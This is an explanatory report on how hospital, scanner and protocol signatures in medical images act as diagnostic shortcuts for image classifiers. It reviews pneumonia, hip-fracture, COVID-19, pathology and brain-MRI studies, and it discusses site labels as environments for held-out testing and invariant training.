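# Acquisition site and scanner as shortcut and as environment label in medical imaging

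## What are site, scanner and protocol labels, and how can they both mislead and help?

A site label identifies the hospital or centre that acquired a medical image. A scanner label identifies the machine, usually by manufacturer and model. A protocol label describes the settings and procedure, such as the sequence of an MRI scan, the view of an X-ray or the stain on a tissue slide. In radiology, most of this information is stored in the DICOM header, the standard metadata block in each image file.

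A site signature is any pattern in an image that reveals where or on what machine it was made. A classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to tell, say, pneumonia from no pneumonia) can learn this signature along with the signs of disease. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another, the classifier can use the signature to guess the diagnosis, but this stops working at a third hospital. A developer who has kept the site labels can compare the hospitals and find out which patterns are associated with the disease in all of them.

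### From patient to file

The way a chest X-ray is taken can depend on how sick the patient is. For patients who can walk to the radiology department, the beam usually passes from back to front. Immobile or critically ill patients more often get the front-to-back view. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (Yayan, 2026) compared the two views in 112,104 radiographs from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health. After adjustment for age and sex, the front-to-back images had 3.27 times the odds of a label for consolidation, which is lung tissue filled with something other than air. Some of the difference between the views comes from geometry. The front-to-back view magnifies the heart, which probably explains its slightly higher odds (1.19 times) of an "enlarged heart" label. Some of the difference surely arises because sicker people get this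 view. The collection does not record how ill each patient was, so Yayan could not separate the two causes.

Hardware also affects the image. According to *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*, digital detectors typically give better images than computed-radiography detectors at the same dose, and mobile machines give noisier images than stationary ones because their generators have less power. Staff also place a side marker, often a small metal L or R, in the field of view, because the body is nearly symmetrical and a radiograph alone does not reliably show left from right. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* cites a case in which doctors operated on the wrong side of a premature baby's chest because there was no marker. The shape and position of the letter depend on local habit.

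Software next turns the detector's reading into a picture for human eyes by sharpening edges, suppressing noise and setting the contrast. Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen (2025), in *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems*, collected images of a standard test object from 497 machines in the United Kingdom. Each of the seven machine models ran between two and seven software versions and between three and ten processing settings. Seven Fujifilm machines had five set-ups between them, with large differences in contrast, and one centre had bespoke processing named after it. So a scanner label that gives only the model name can cover images that look quite different. Even two test images from the same machine, taken five months apart, differ visibly because someone had changed the processing in between.

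CT software computes an image from raw measurements using a filter, or kernel, that makes the image softer or sharper. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, ran one lung-nodule detector on pairs of images that came from the same raw scans and differed only in the kernel. The measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, enough to move 8 of 155 nodules (5.2%) across a size threshold that guides follow-up. Four simple pixel measurements of noise and sharpness identified the reconstruction with an AUC of about 0.95. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The DICOM header could not replace these measurements, because its kernel field could contain "STANDARD" for different reconstructions.

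A laboratory prepares a digital tissue slide by fixing the tissue, embedding it, cutting a thin section, staining it and scanning it, and each step can alter the image. To isolate the effect of staining, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026), in *Staining normalization in histopathology*, sent sections from the same tissue blocks to 66 laboratories in 11 countries, and the resulting colours differed drastically. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, had 30 British hospital laboratories stain serial sections of 14 tumours, then ran the slides through three scanners. *SCORPION*, by Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), has the cleanest design for isolating the scanner's effect. They scanned 48 slides on five machines and cut the same 480 regions out of each set of scans. Features computed by a standard network easily separated the scanners when each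 patch was compared with the same region from a reference scanner, but the scanners overlapped heavily when all the patches were plotted together, because variation in the tissue hid the differences between them.

The compression setting used to store a slide image is another trace of the site it came from. An uncompressed slide image can exceed 55 GB, so pathology relies on lossy compression, commonly JPEG. *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images* (2026) describes the quality setting, from 0 to 100, that controls how much detail the file loses.

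### Shortcuts, and why the usual test misses them

The usual way to train a classifier is to pool all the images, ignore which site each came from, and adjust the model until its average error is as small as possible. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), or "ordinary training" in this report. It favours any pattern that lowers the error, whether or not a doctor would accept it as evidence.

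A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease and fails elsewhere. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores well on new pictures with the same layout, but does no better than guessing when the shapes move to other corners, because it learned position rather than shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position and the number of white pixels), and testing on similar pictures can't show which one the network uses.

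Medical studies have this problem because they commonly split one pool of images at random into training and test sets. Both sets then contain the same hospitals, with the same markers and the same mix of patients. Such test data are called internal, while test data from hospitals that contributed nothing to training are called external. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) centres on this distinction. The AUC does not protect against the problem, because many of the pairs it counts in a pooled test set match a sick patient from one hospital with a healthy patient from another. A model that recognises the hospitals can rank such a pair correctly without using any information from the lungs.

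### How a site comes to predict disease

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) use an arrow diagram to show what causes an image. A disease that shows in the body alters the anatomy, which in turn causes the image. Another arrow runs from the setting to the image, because scanner and protocol affect how the anatomy appears. Castro and colleagues use that arrow to contrast training data with test data, but it can equally be used to contrast one hospital with another.

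A model can use the site signature as a shortcut for diagnosis only if the site is also correlated with the disease or its label. If two hospitals used different scanners but saw the same mix of patients and labelled them alike, the signature would be easy to detect but useless for diagnosis. Referral links site to disease when a specialist centre receives the hard cases or a ward for very ill patients has its own portable machine. Labelling links site to label when one hospital counts "possible pneumonia" in a report as a positive and another does not.

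Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, divide the image into features that the disease causes, x_Z, and features that reveal the patient's group, x_A. A dataset is unbiased if p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A), meaning that the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label y once the disease features are known. They focus mainly on groups such as sex and race, but in one of their worked examples, clinics in different locations refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease, so the location carries information about how advanced the disease is.

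Castro and colleagues also classify the ways two datasets can differ. Four of these account for most differences between hospitals' datasets. Below, X is the image, Y the label and Z the patient's true anatomy.

- With an acquisition difference, the same anatomy produces a different image, so P(X | Z) changes. Scanner, resolution, contrast and protocol belong here. *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on stress-testing medical image models, adds patient positioning and image markings, which puts side markers in this group.
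- With a prevalence difference, the disease is more common at one hospital, so P(Y) changes. A developer who knows the rate at the new hospital can correct for it by giving more weight to training cases of whichever class is more frequent there.
- With a population difference, the patients themselves vary in age, sex, ethnicity or habits, so P(Z) changes. For tasks in which an expert derives the label from the image, such as outlining an organ, a sufficiently flexible model carries over as it is, provided that its training data included patients of the new kind.
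- With an annotation difference, two hospitals would label the same image differently, so P(Y | X) changes. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution here short of recalibrating the labels or doing some of them again.

(Their fifth kind, manifestation, covers a disease that takes a different form in the body from one population to another.)

Hospitals usually differ in several ways at once, and these combinations can mislead a model. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of younger men, but used in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners and older patients. Because age affects cancer risk and image quality is correlated with age, the model may learn that image quality predicts cancer.

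The right correction depends on how the sites differ. Methods that make images from two sites look alike suit differences in acquisition, but Castro and colleagues warn that these methods can fail or even do harm when prevalence also differs. Jones and Glocker argue that opposite causal explanations can fit the same data equally well, so every method for removing or measuring bias rests on an assumption that the data alone cannot supply. Choosing that assumption requires knowing how the hospital referred, scanned and labelled its patients.

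A visible site signature does not prove that a model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it, and calls for experiments that change the suspected cue while holding the clinical content fixed, then check whether the prediction changes.

### What the site label adds

Most uses of site labels as a remedy rest on an idea from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels. In pictures from one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in pictures from another, 90% do. Pooling the pictures leaves a strong link between "cow" and "green". Keeping the countries separate shows that the link varies, which is a reason to distrust it. Each country is an environment, meaning a group of data gathered under one set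 of conditions. Shuffling the environments together destroys the information needed to tell a stable pattern from an accidental one.

An invented example shows the same thing with hospitals. Hospital A contributes 900 chest X-rays and hospital B contributes 100, and half the patients at each have pneumonia. At A, the wards, where most of the sick patients are, use round side markers and the outpatient clinic uses square ones. B does the reverse. Some of the images show an opacity, a pale patch in the lung.

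| Patients with pneumonia among images showing | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| a round marker | 405 of 450 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |
| a square marker | 45 of 450 (10%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |
| a lung opacity | 315 of 450 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| no lung opacity | 135 of 450 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |

Ordinary training uses only the pooled data in the last column, where the marker is the better cue. If marker and opacity are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis, the pooled data give a patient with a clear chest and a round marker a (0.82 × 0.30) / (0.82 × 0.30 + 0.18 × 0.70), or 66%, chance of pneumonia. At hospital B the true figure is below 5%. Whenever the two cues disagree, the pooled rule follows the marker, so the opacity never changes the predicted diagnosis. The rule would still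 score 82% accuracy on a random test split. The two middle columns reveal the problem because the marker's link to pneumonia reverses between them while the opacity's does not, but making those columns requires a record of the site.

One problem is that a network may recognise the hospital from other traces in the image and learn a separate marker rule for each hospital. Jones and Glocker write the prediction as a weighted sum over groups, p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) p(a | x), where p(a | x) is the probability that image x comes from group a. If the groups are hospitals and the image almost certainly identifies its hospital, the sum reduces to that hospital's own rule. Such a network would be right about 90% of the time at both A and B, but could still be worthless at a third hospital with different practices.

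The comparison can also miss shortcuts, because it reveals only what varies among the recorded sites. If both hospitals had used round markers on their wards, the marker would have looked as trustworthy as the opacity. A cue can be stable nearly everywhere without being a sign of lung disease, and the front-to-back view is probably an example.

Developers use the label in four ways. They can split the data by site, so that the hospitals in the test set contribute nothing to training or tuning (held-out-site testing). They can correct the images or the features computed from them, either by adjusting them until sites become comparable (harmonization) or by training the network until a second network can no longer predict the site from the first network's features (adversarial unlearning). They can treat each hospital as an environment and train for patterns whose link to disease stays the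 same across all of them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with ordinary training by testing models on hospitals they had never seen. Developers can also organise federated learning by site, with each hospital as a client that trains on its own images and shares only model parameters or summaries.

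## Have X-ray classifiers relied on the hospital or the machine?

Recognising the hospital or machine, relying on it, and making worse diagnoses as a result are three different things. Showing that the reliance worsens diagnoses requires a fair comparison with a classifier that had no site cue to use. The best-known evidence dates from 2018 to 2023 and concerns networks that are now old.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

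The founding case is the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, which used 158,323 chest radiographs: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's patient network. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues attributed the gap to differences in patients and labelling. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, and the hospital's labels included pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

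They trained one network simply to name the hospital system. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%). The metal side markers were strong clues, but the network could do without them. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. (A square in a network's last layer also draws on the surrounding parts of the image, so this is less local than it sounds.)

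They then trained pneumonia classifiers on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both. The table gives the AUC of each classifier on four test sets.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the classifier trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set. This is odd because the pooled set combines the two hospitals' test sets, and on each of those the classifier did no better than one trained at that hospital alone.

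The extra comes from pairs of patients at different hospitals. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Let a be the share of all positive cases that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of all negative cases that do. Draw one positive and one negative case at random. The positive case ranks higher if it comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH, which has probability a(1 − b). If both come from the same hospital they tie, and a tie counts half. So

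AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b)/2.

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images, so a is 0.915. It also supplied 27,881 of the 138,648 negative images, so b is 0.201. The rule therefore has an AUC of 0.857 without using any medical information. Zech and colleagues ran the same rule on their test set and got an AUC of 0.861.

The counts also suggest that the trained classifier used the hospital as a cue. About 73% of all pairs match a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient, 2% are the other way round, and 25% come from a single hospital. Given its AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within the hospitals, the classifier must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach 0.931, and sorting by hospital alone would get about the same share right. A classifier that was only moderately good at finding pneumonia within a hospital would be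 unlikely to do this from the lungs alone. These figures are approximate because the counts are for the whole collection and the AUCs are for the test part.

The study gives good evidence that the classifier relied on the hospital, but weaker evidence of harm than the usual summary, "0.931 inside, 0.815 outside", suggests. The 0.815 in Indiana was higher than either single-hospital classifier achieved there (0.725 and 0.756). The fall from 0.931 mostly reflects an inflated internal figure, and there is no sign that pooling the two hospitals made the classifier worse for Indiana's patients. Whether it did remains uncertain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

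A second experiment bears more directly on harm. Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column applies the formula above to the two hospitals' rates.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Name of cohort | AUC from hospital alone | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
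|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | Mount Sinai severe | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | Mount Sinai mild | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | Balanced | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | NIH mild | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | NIH severe | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the classifier did on new patients from the same two hospitals, regardless of which had the higher rate. In Indiana, every unbalanced cohort gave a lower AUC than the balanced one. Since the amount of data and the overall rate were fixed, the imbalance seems to have harmed performance there. But the Indiana intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort, 0.552 to 0.730 for the one most skewed towards Mount Sinai), and the significance tests compare each internal AUC with its own external one, not the Indiana AUCs with each other.

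### One hospital is not one environment

Networks can also detect differences between machines within one hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether Mount Sinai's portable radiographs came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 5,805 ward images and 449 emergency images. When they inspected the images by hand, they found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia classifier could have used the machine as a shortcut. Using "Mount Sinai" as the environment label would have put both machines in one group and hidden the difference from the developer. Zech and colleagues did not check whether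 their pneumonia classifier used the department, so the result shows only that a network can recognise it.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested whether X-ray classifiers use information about the patient and the hospital. They trained networks on 17,587 hip radiographs to predict fracture, five facts about the patient, and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the department, the scanner and whether the order was marked "priority". All 20 predictions beat chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for identifying the scanner model and 0.78 for detecting fracture. Even in features from a network not trained on hip X-rays, the scanner accounted for more of the variation between images than any other variable.

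The hospital facts were informative about fractures. Those known when the image was taken predicted a fracture with an AUC of 0.89, well above the image itself, and adding the image to them brought no improvement. To find out whether the image classifier was picking up the same facts from the pixels, Badgeley and colleagues left the classifier alone and changed the test set. They kept the 207 fractures and chose roughly as many fracture-free images to go with them, matching the two groups on more and more variables:

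- With fracture-free images chosen at random, the AUC was 0.77.
- Matching on age and sex left it at 0.76.
- Matching on all the patient facts, which included pain and a recent fall, brought it down to 0.67.
- Matching on the hospital facts as well brought it down to 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which is no better than chance.

This is strong evidence that the classifier relied on something other than the fracture. The last step matched on all the hospital facts at once, so the result can't be attributed to the scanner alone. Matching may also have made the task harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Someone without a fracture who arrived as a priority case after a fall may well have another injury, and that hip is presumably harder to identify as unfractured than a randomly chosen one.

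The result also does not hold for every classifier. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the same procedure to a hip-fracture detector by Gale and colleagues, its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, but the AUC should still have dropped at least a little if the detector relied heavily on patient or process information.

Badgeley and colleagues worried that a doctor would count the same evidence twice. A doctor who knows that the patient has just fallen may add that knowledge to a computer score that already reflects it. They simulated such a doctor with a naive Bayes rule, which treats its inputs as independent. Combining the image score with the patient facts in this way gave an AUC of 0.84, a small loss compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. They did not test for harm at another hospital.

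### COVID-19 and the separate sources

During the COVID-19 pandemic, public images of the disease were scarce, and many developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. The source of each image then matched its diagnosis exactly, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing the source alone. Training a network to ignore the source would not work in this case, because it would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

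DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), rebuilt such a dataset. The positives were 408 radiographs that an online repository had gathered from publication figures and websites, and the negatives were 112,120 radiographs from the NIH. Networks trained on this mixture did well on new images from it but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting a smaller drop because both classes came from one region. These networks also did well on new images from their own dataset and badly on images from elsewhere, apparently because the positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one, in different years.

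DeGrave and colleagues checked a few benign explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to pick up odd cues, showed the same gap. The gap also remained when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. This test addressed the possibility that the Spanish patients had the virus but healthy-looking lungs.

Their best evidence comes from altering the images. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had significantly smaller effects. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the positive images, and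 the predicted odds rose about 700-fold. The lungs were the same before and after, so a classifier that relied on them should hardly have reacted. These figures come from individual images and are weak evidence of the average effect.

DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a classifier can use a shortcut and still score well on an external test. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the beam had passed from front to back, and these also performed well on external images. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use either feature if it is linked to the disease in both the training and the external images. The difference in patient positioning was present in both of their collections. They concluded that only a minority of their COVID-19 classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) shows that patient attributes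 can cause the same problem. Networks could identify sex with an AUC of 0.96 and age with 0.90. When the training images were skewed towards older patients, a heart-failure classifier trained by the standard method reached an AUC of only 0.66, compared with 0.84 for one trained to avoid the shortcut.

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, used a harsher test in which they reversed the sources of the positive and negative images. Both of their collections contained positives and negatives. BIMCV came from 11 medical centres around Valencia, and COVIDx was compiled from six online repositories. Four networks trained on COVIDx positives and BIMCV negatives detected 84% to 94% of the positives among new images from the same mixture, but only 4% to 8% when tested on BIMCV positives and COVIDx negatives.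 Every network missed at least 270 of the 300 positives in that reversed test, whereas a coin flip would miss about 150. The effect was less extreme when the training and test combinations were swapped. The networks still detected 42% to 80% of the positives, but they raised more false alarms than correct ones.

Dhont and colleagues hid the markers by blacking out everything except the lungs, before both training and testing, but networks trained on COVIDx still performed well on COVIDx and poorly on BIMCV. The remaining cue had to be inside the lung area, and they attribute it to overall differences in pixel values, such as contrast and noise.

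Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, built a tool to look for cues of this kind before anyone trains a diagnostic model. They took 46,894 chest radiographs without any findings, split them randomly in half and altered the sharpness of one half. Because none of the images show disease, a network trained to tell the halves apart can only learn sharpness. They trained a second network to detect contrast in the same way.

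Zhang and colleagues then validated each detector on a COVID-19 collection from Henry Ford Health, where positives and negatives came from the same hospitals in the same months. As required, the detectors performed near chance on the original images and almost perfectly once the cue had been added to one class. On the public collection COVIDx, the sharpness detector separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81, although neither had been trained on COVID-19 labels. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, including BIMCV, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

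A detector of this kind finds shortcuts that a model could use. To see what happens when a model trains on such data, Zhang and colleagues compared a COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx with one trained on the Henry Ford images, a collection of similar size:

| Training collection | Internal test | University of Wisconsin | BIMCV | MIDRC (US, many institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
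| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The comparison missing in Indiana is available here, and the classifier with the shortcut is much worse at all three outside sites. Labels may explain some of the gap, since Henry Ford's all came from PCR tests and those in COVIDx had mixed origins, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

None of this shows that the models harmed patients. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a PCR test. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for treatment or only for research.

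### When a second hospital makes things worse

When a model fails at new hospitals, a standard remedy is to add training data from other hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four large public collections of chest radiographs and treating each as one hospital. They trained a classifier on data from one hospital, added data from a second, and tested on both. They made 108 comparisons, covering 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels.

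Compton and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy. They divided the patients in each pair of hospitals into four groups (sick and healthy patients at each hospital) and took the accuracy in the group with the worst result. Gains in other groups can't offset losses in the worst group, as they can in an average. Adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. This was a favourable setting, because the extra images came from a hospital included in the test. When they kept the total number of training images constant, the share rose to 51%.

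They attribute this to the hospital shortcut. If hospital A has more disease than hospital B, a rule that labels everyone at A sick and everyone at B healthy is correct for the sick at A and the healthy at B, and wrong for everyone else. A classifier that starts to use the rule should get better on the patients it labels correctly and worse on the rest. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases. A classifier that made better use of real signs of disease would not be expected to get worse on any group.

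A lower overall disease rate could explain part of the loss, even if the classifier recognised neither hospital. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers that rate, so a classifier with a fixed cut-off will tend to call fewer people sick at both hospitals. Consistent with this, the losses were usually larger when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original. However, a general shift like this would push results for the two sets of patients in roughly the same direction, so it can't easily account for the 37 cases in which they moved apart.

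Adding data from another hospital almost always improved results for an enlarged heart but often worsened them for pneumonia, even though the rates of both conditions differ a lot between the collections. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the classifier relies less on clues to the hospital. The classifiers did very poorly on pneumonia, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16%.

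In these experiments, networks could also recognize which collection an X-ray came from. A network given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of an image could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. It could identify the right one of the four 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A patch that small in the middle of the chest is very unlikely to contain a side marker. The features of every disease classifier trained in the experiments could also be used to tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals the classifier had never seen. The same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease itself.

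An obvious fix is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two disease rates match. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt performance, balancing beat training on the unbalanced data 45 times, but it beat training on a single hospital only 33 times. In the 61 cases where the second hospital had not hurt, balancing worsened performance 26 times, probably because it discards images. So a developer who knows that two hospitals differ in prevalence still has to test which option works best.

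### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Many developers now start from a network pretrained on a large collection of images, often together with the radiologists' reports. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models of this kind by which images each one places close together. On chest radiographs, the agreement between models depended more on the source collection and the view than on the medical findings. The site signature is evidently still prominent in the features of current models, though this does not show whether a diagnostic model built on those features would use it.

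Large drops on outside data still occur. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026), a tuberculosis classifier had an AUC of 0.999 on images from its own collection and 0.629 on each of two others. These AUCs are very similar to those for COVIDx, but Akhtar and colleagues did not test for site cues. Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of comparison patients can affect the AUC about as much as where the image was made. When they tested four pretrained models on one set of tuberculosis images and replaced the healthy comparison patients with patients from the same collection who had other illnesses, the AUC fell by between 0.075 and 0.306.

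*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), which reports on a competition, compares results on Spanish images with those on outside images from the NIH. Scoliosis accounted for 80% of the 305 Spanish test images, while radiologists had screened and confirmed the NIH images. The paper warns against concluding from this comparison that outside images are easier to classify or that the problem of transferring models between hospitals is solved.

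Removing a suspected shortcut from the images is a more informative test. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) wrote software that finds text and markers on a radiograph and paints over them. They trained networks to tell front-to-back from back-to-front views. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the text was removed, so it had been using the text. Networks trained without text did well. The method would work just as well for networks that diagnose disease.

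Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of whether classifiers rely on the machine itself, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*. They trained simple classifiers on features from MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest radiographs and reports, using images from a Spanish hospital with two makes of machine, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. In the training data, a collapsed lung was nearly eight times as common on the Philips images (0.64% against 0.08%), whereas an enlarged heart was about equally common on both. The make of machine therefore offers a shortcut for diagnosing a collapsed lung but practically none for an enlarged heart.

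For the enlarged heart, the AUC was 0.917 on one make, 0.893 on the other and, as expected, between the two on both together, at 0.905. For the collapsed lung, it was 0.852 and 0.801 on the separate makes but 0.875 on both together. Zech and colleagues also saw a pooled AUC above both of its parts with their two hospitals. By the formula given earlier, sorting these test images by make alone would give an AUC of about 0.73.

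This suggests, though only weakly, that the classifier relied on the machine. The test set had only four collapsed lungs from Imaging Dynamics machines, and the Philips images may have scored higher because those patients were visibly sicker. Pedersen and colleagues also measured prediction confidence at 17 successive depths of the network. For the collapsed lung, confidence jumped in the early layers. Earlier work with artificial noise had found that shortcuts spread across the whole image tend to appear in those layers. They saw no shortcut pattern for the enlarged heart. They could not identify the cue, because the Imaging Dynamics images also have an "R" in the corner.

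## Do tissue slides, brain scans and foundation models carry the same site signature?

Networks can identify the source of brain scans and tissue slides with high accuracy, but from different physical traces in each case. These images lack the most obvious giveaways in chest radiographs, such as metal side markers. Software usually strips away the skull before a classifier gets a brain scan, and pathology models work on small tiles that show little except tissue.

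### Brain scans

An MRI scanner puts the head in a strong magnetic field, sends in radio pulses and computes an image from the signals that come back. *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets* (Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl, 2020) lists what changes the image: the field strength, the manufacturer, the gradients that encode position, the pulse sequence and the position of the head. Reconstruction software also leaves traces, especially when it has to fill in measurements that the scan skipped to save time. The usual T1-weighted images are not quantitative, so the same tissue can have a different brightness value on each scanner.

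Using a shared protocol doesn't eliminate differences between scanners. ADNI, a large Alzheimer's project, uses an optimized sequence at all its sites. Earlier work cited by Wachinger and colleagues found that even there, the measured volumes of a person's brain compartments varied about ten times as much between scanners as between repeat scans on one scanner.

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, tested something close to a best case for matching data across sites. They used brain scans of 296 people from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, matched on age and sex. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners and very similar sequences. After standard preprocessing, the remaining differences were not obvious to the eye, but a random forest, a fairly simple classifier made of many decision trees, still identified the right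 study for 97.0% of the scans. When they also stretched every brain to a standard size, accuracy rose to 98.8%, possibly because the stretching leaves traces of its own. They then replaced the scans with maps of probable grey matter, which should describe anatomy rather than brightness, and accuracy was 80% to 97%, depending on the software and the alignment.

To test how this affects prediction, they trained classifiers to tell women's brains from men's. The right-hand column shows accuracy after the stretching, which removes brain size as a clue to sex.

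| Scans used | Brain size kept | Brain size removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cam-CAN only | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| UK Biobank only | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| Both, sexes balanced | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Both, sexes split 80/20 in one study and 20/80 in the other | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| Women from Cam-CAN, men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Train on Cam-CAN, test on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Train on UK Biobank, test on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

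When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, accuracy reached 99.0%, almost the same as the accuracy for identifying the study. Removing brain size made the real task harder and the shortcut version easier.

The classifiers in the last two rows each trained on a single study with nearly equal numbers of women and men, so they had no site shortcut to learn. Accuracy still fell to 62.2% in the worst case, compared with 77.7% for a classifier trained and tested on Cam-CAN. The same anatomy evidently looks different enough on another scanner to cause classification errors. A drop in performance at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut.

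Wachinger and colleagues tried a larger version of the naming task with scans from 17 studies. Their full collection had 35,320 scans, but they used only some of those from the two largest studies so that these would not dominate. The classifier's only inputs were 55 volumes and 70 cortical thicknesses that software had measured from the scans. It named the right study 71.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% by chance.

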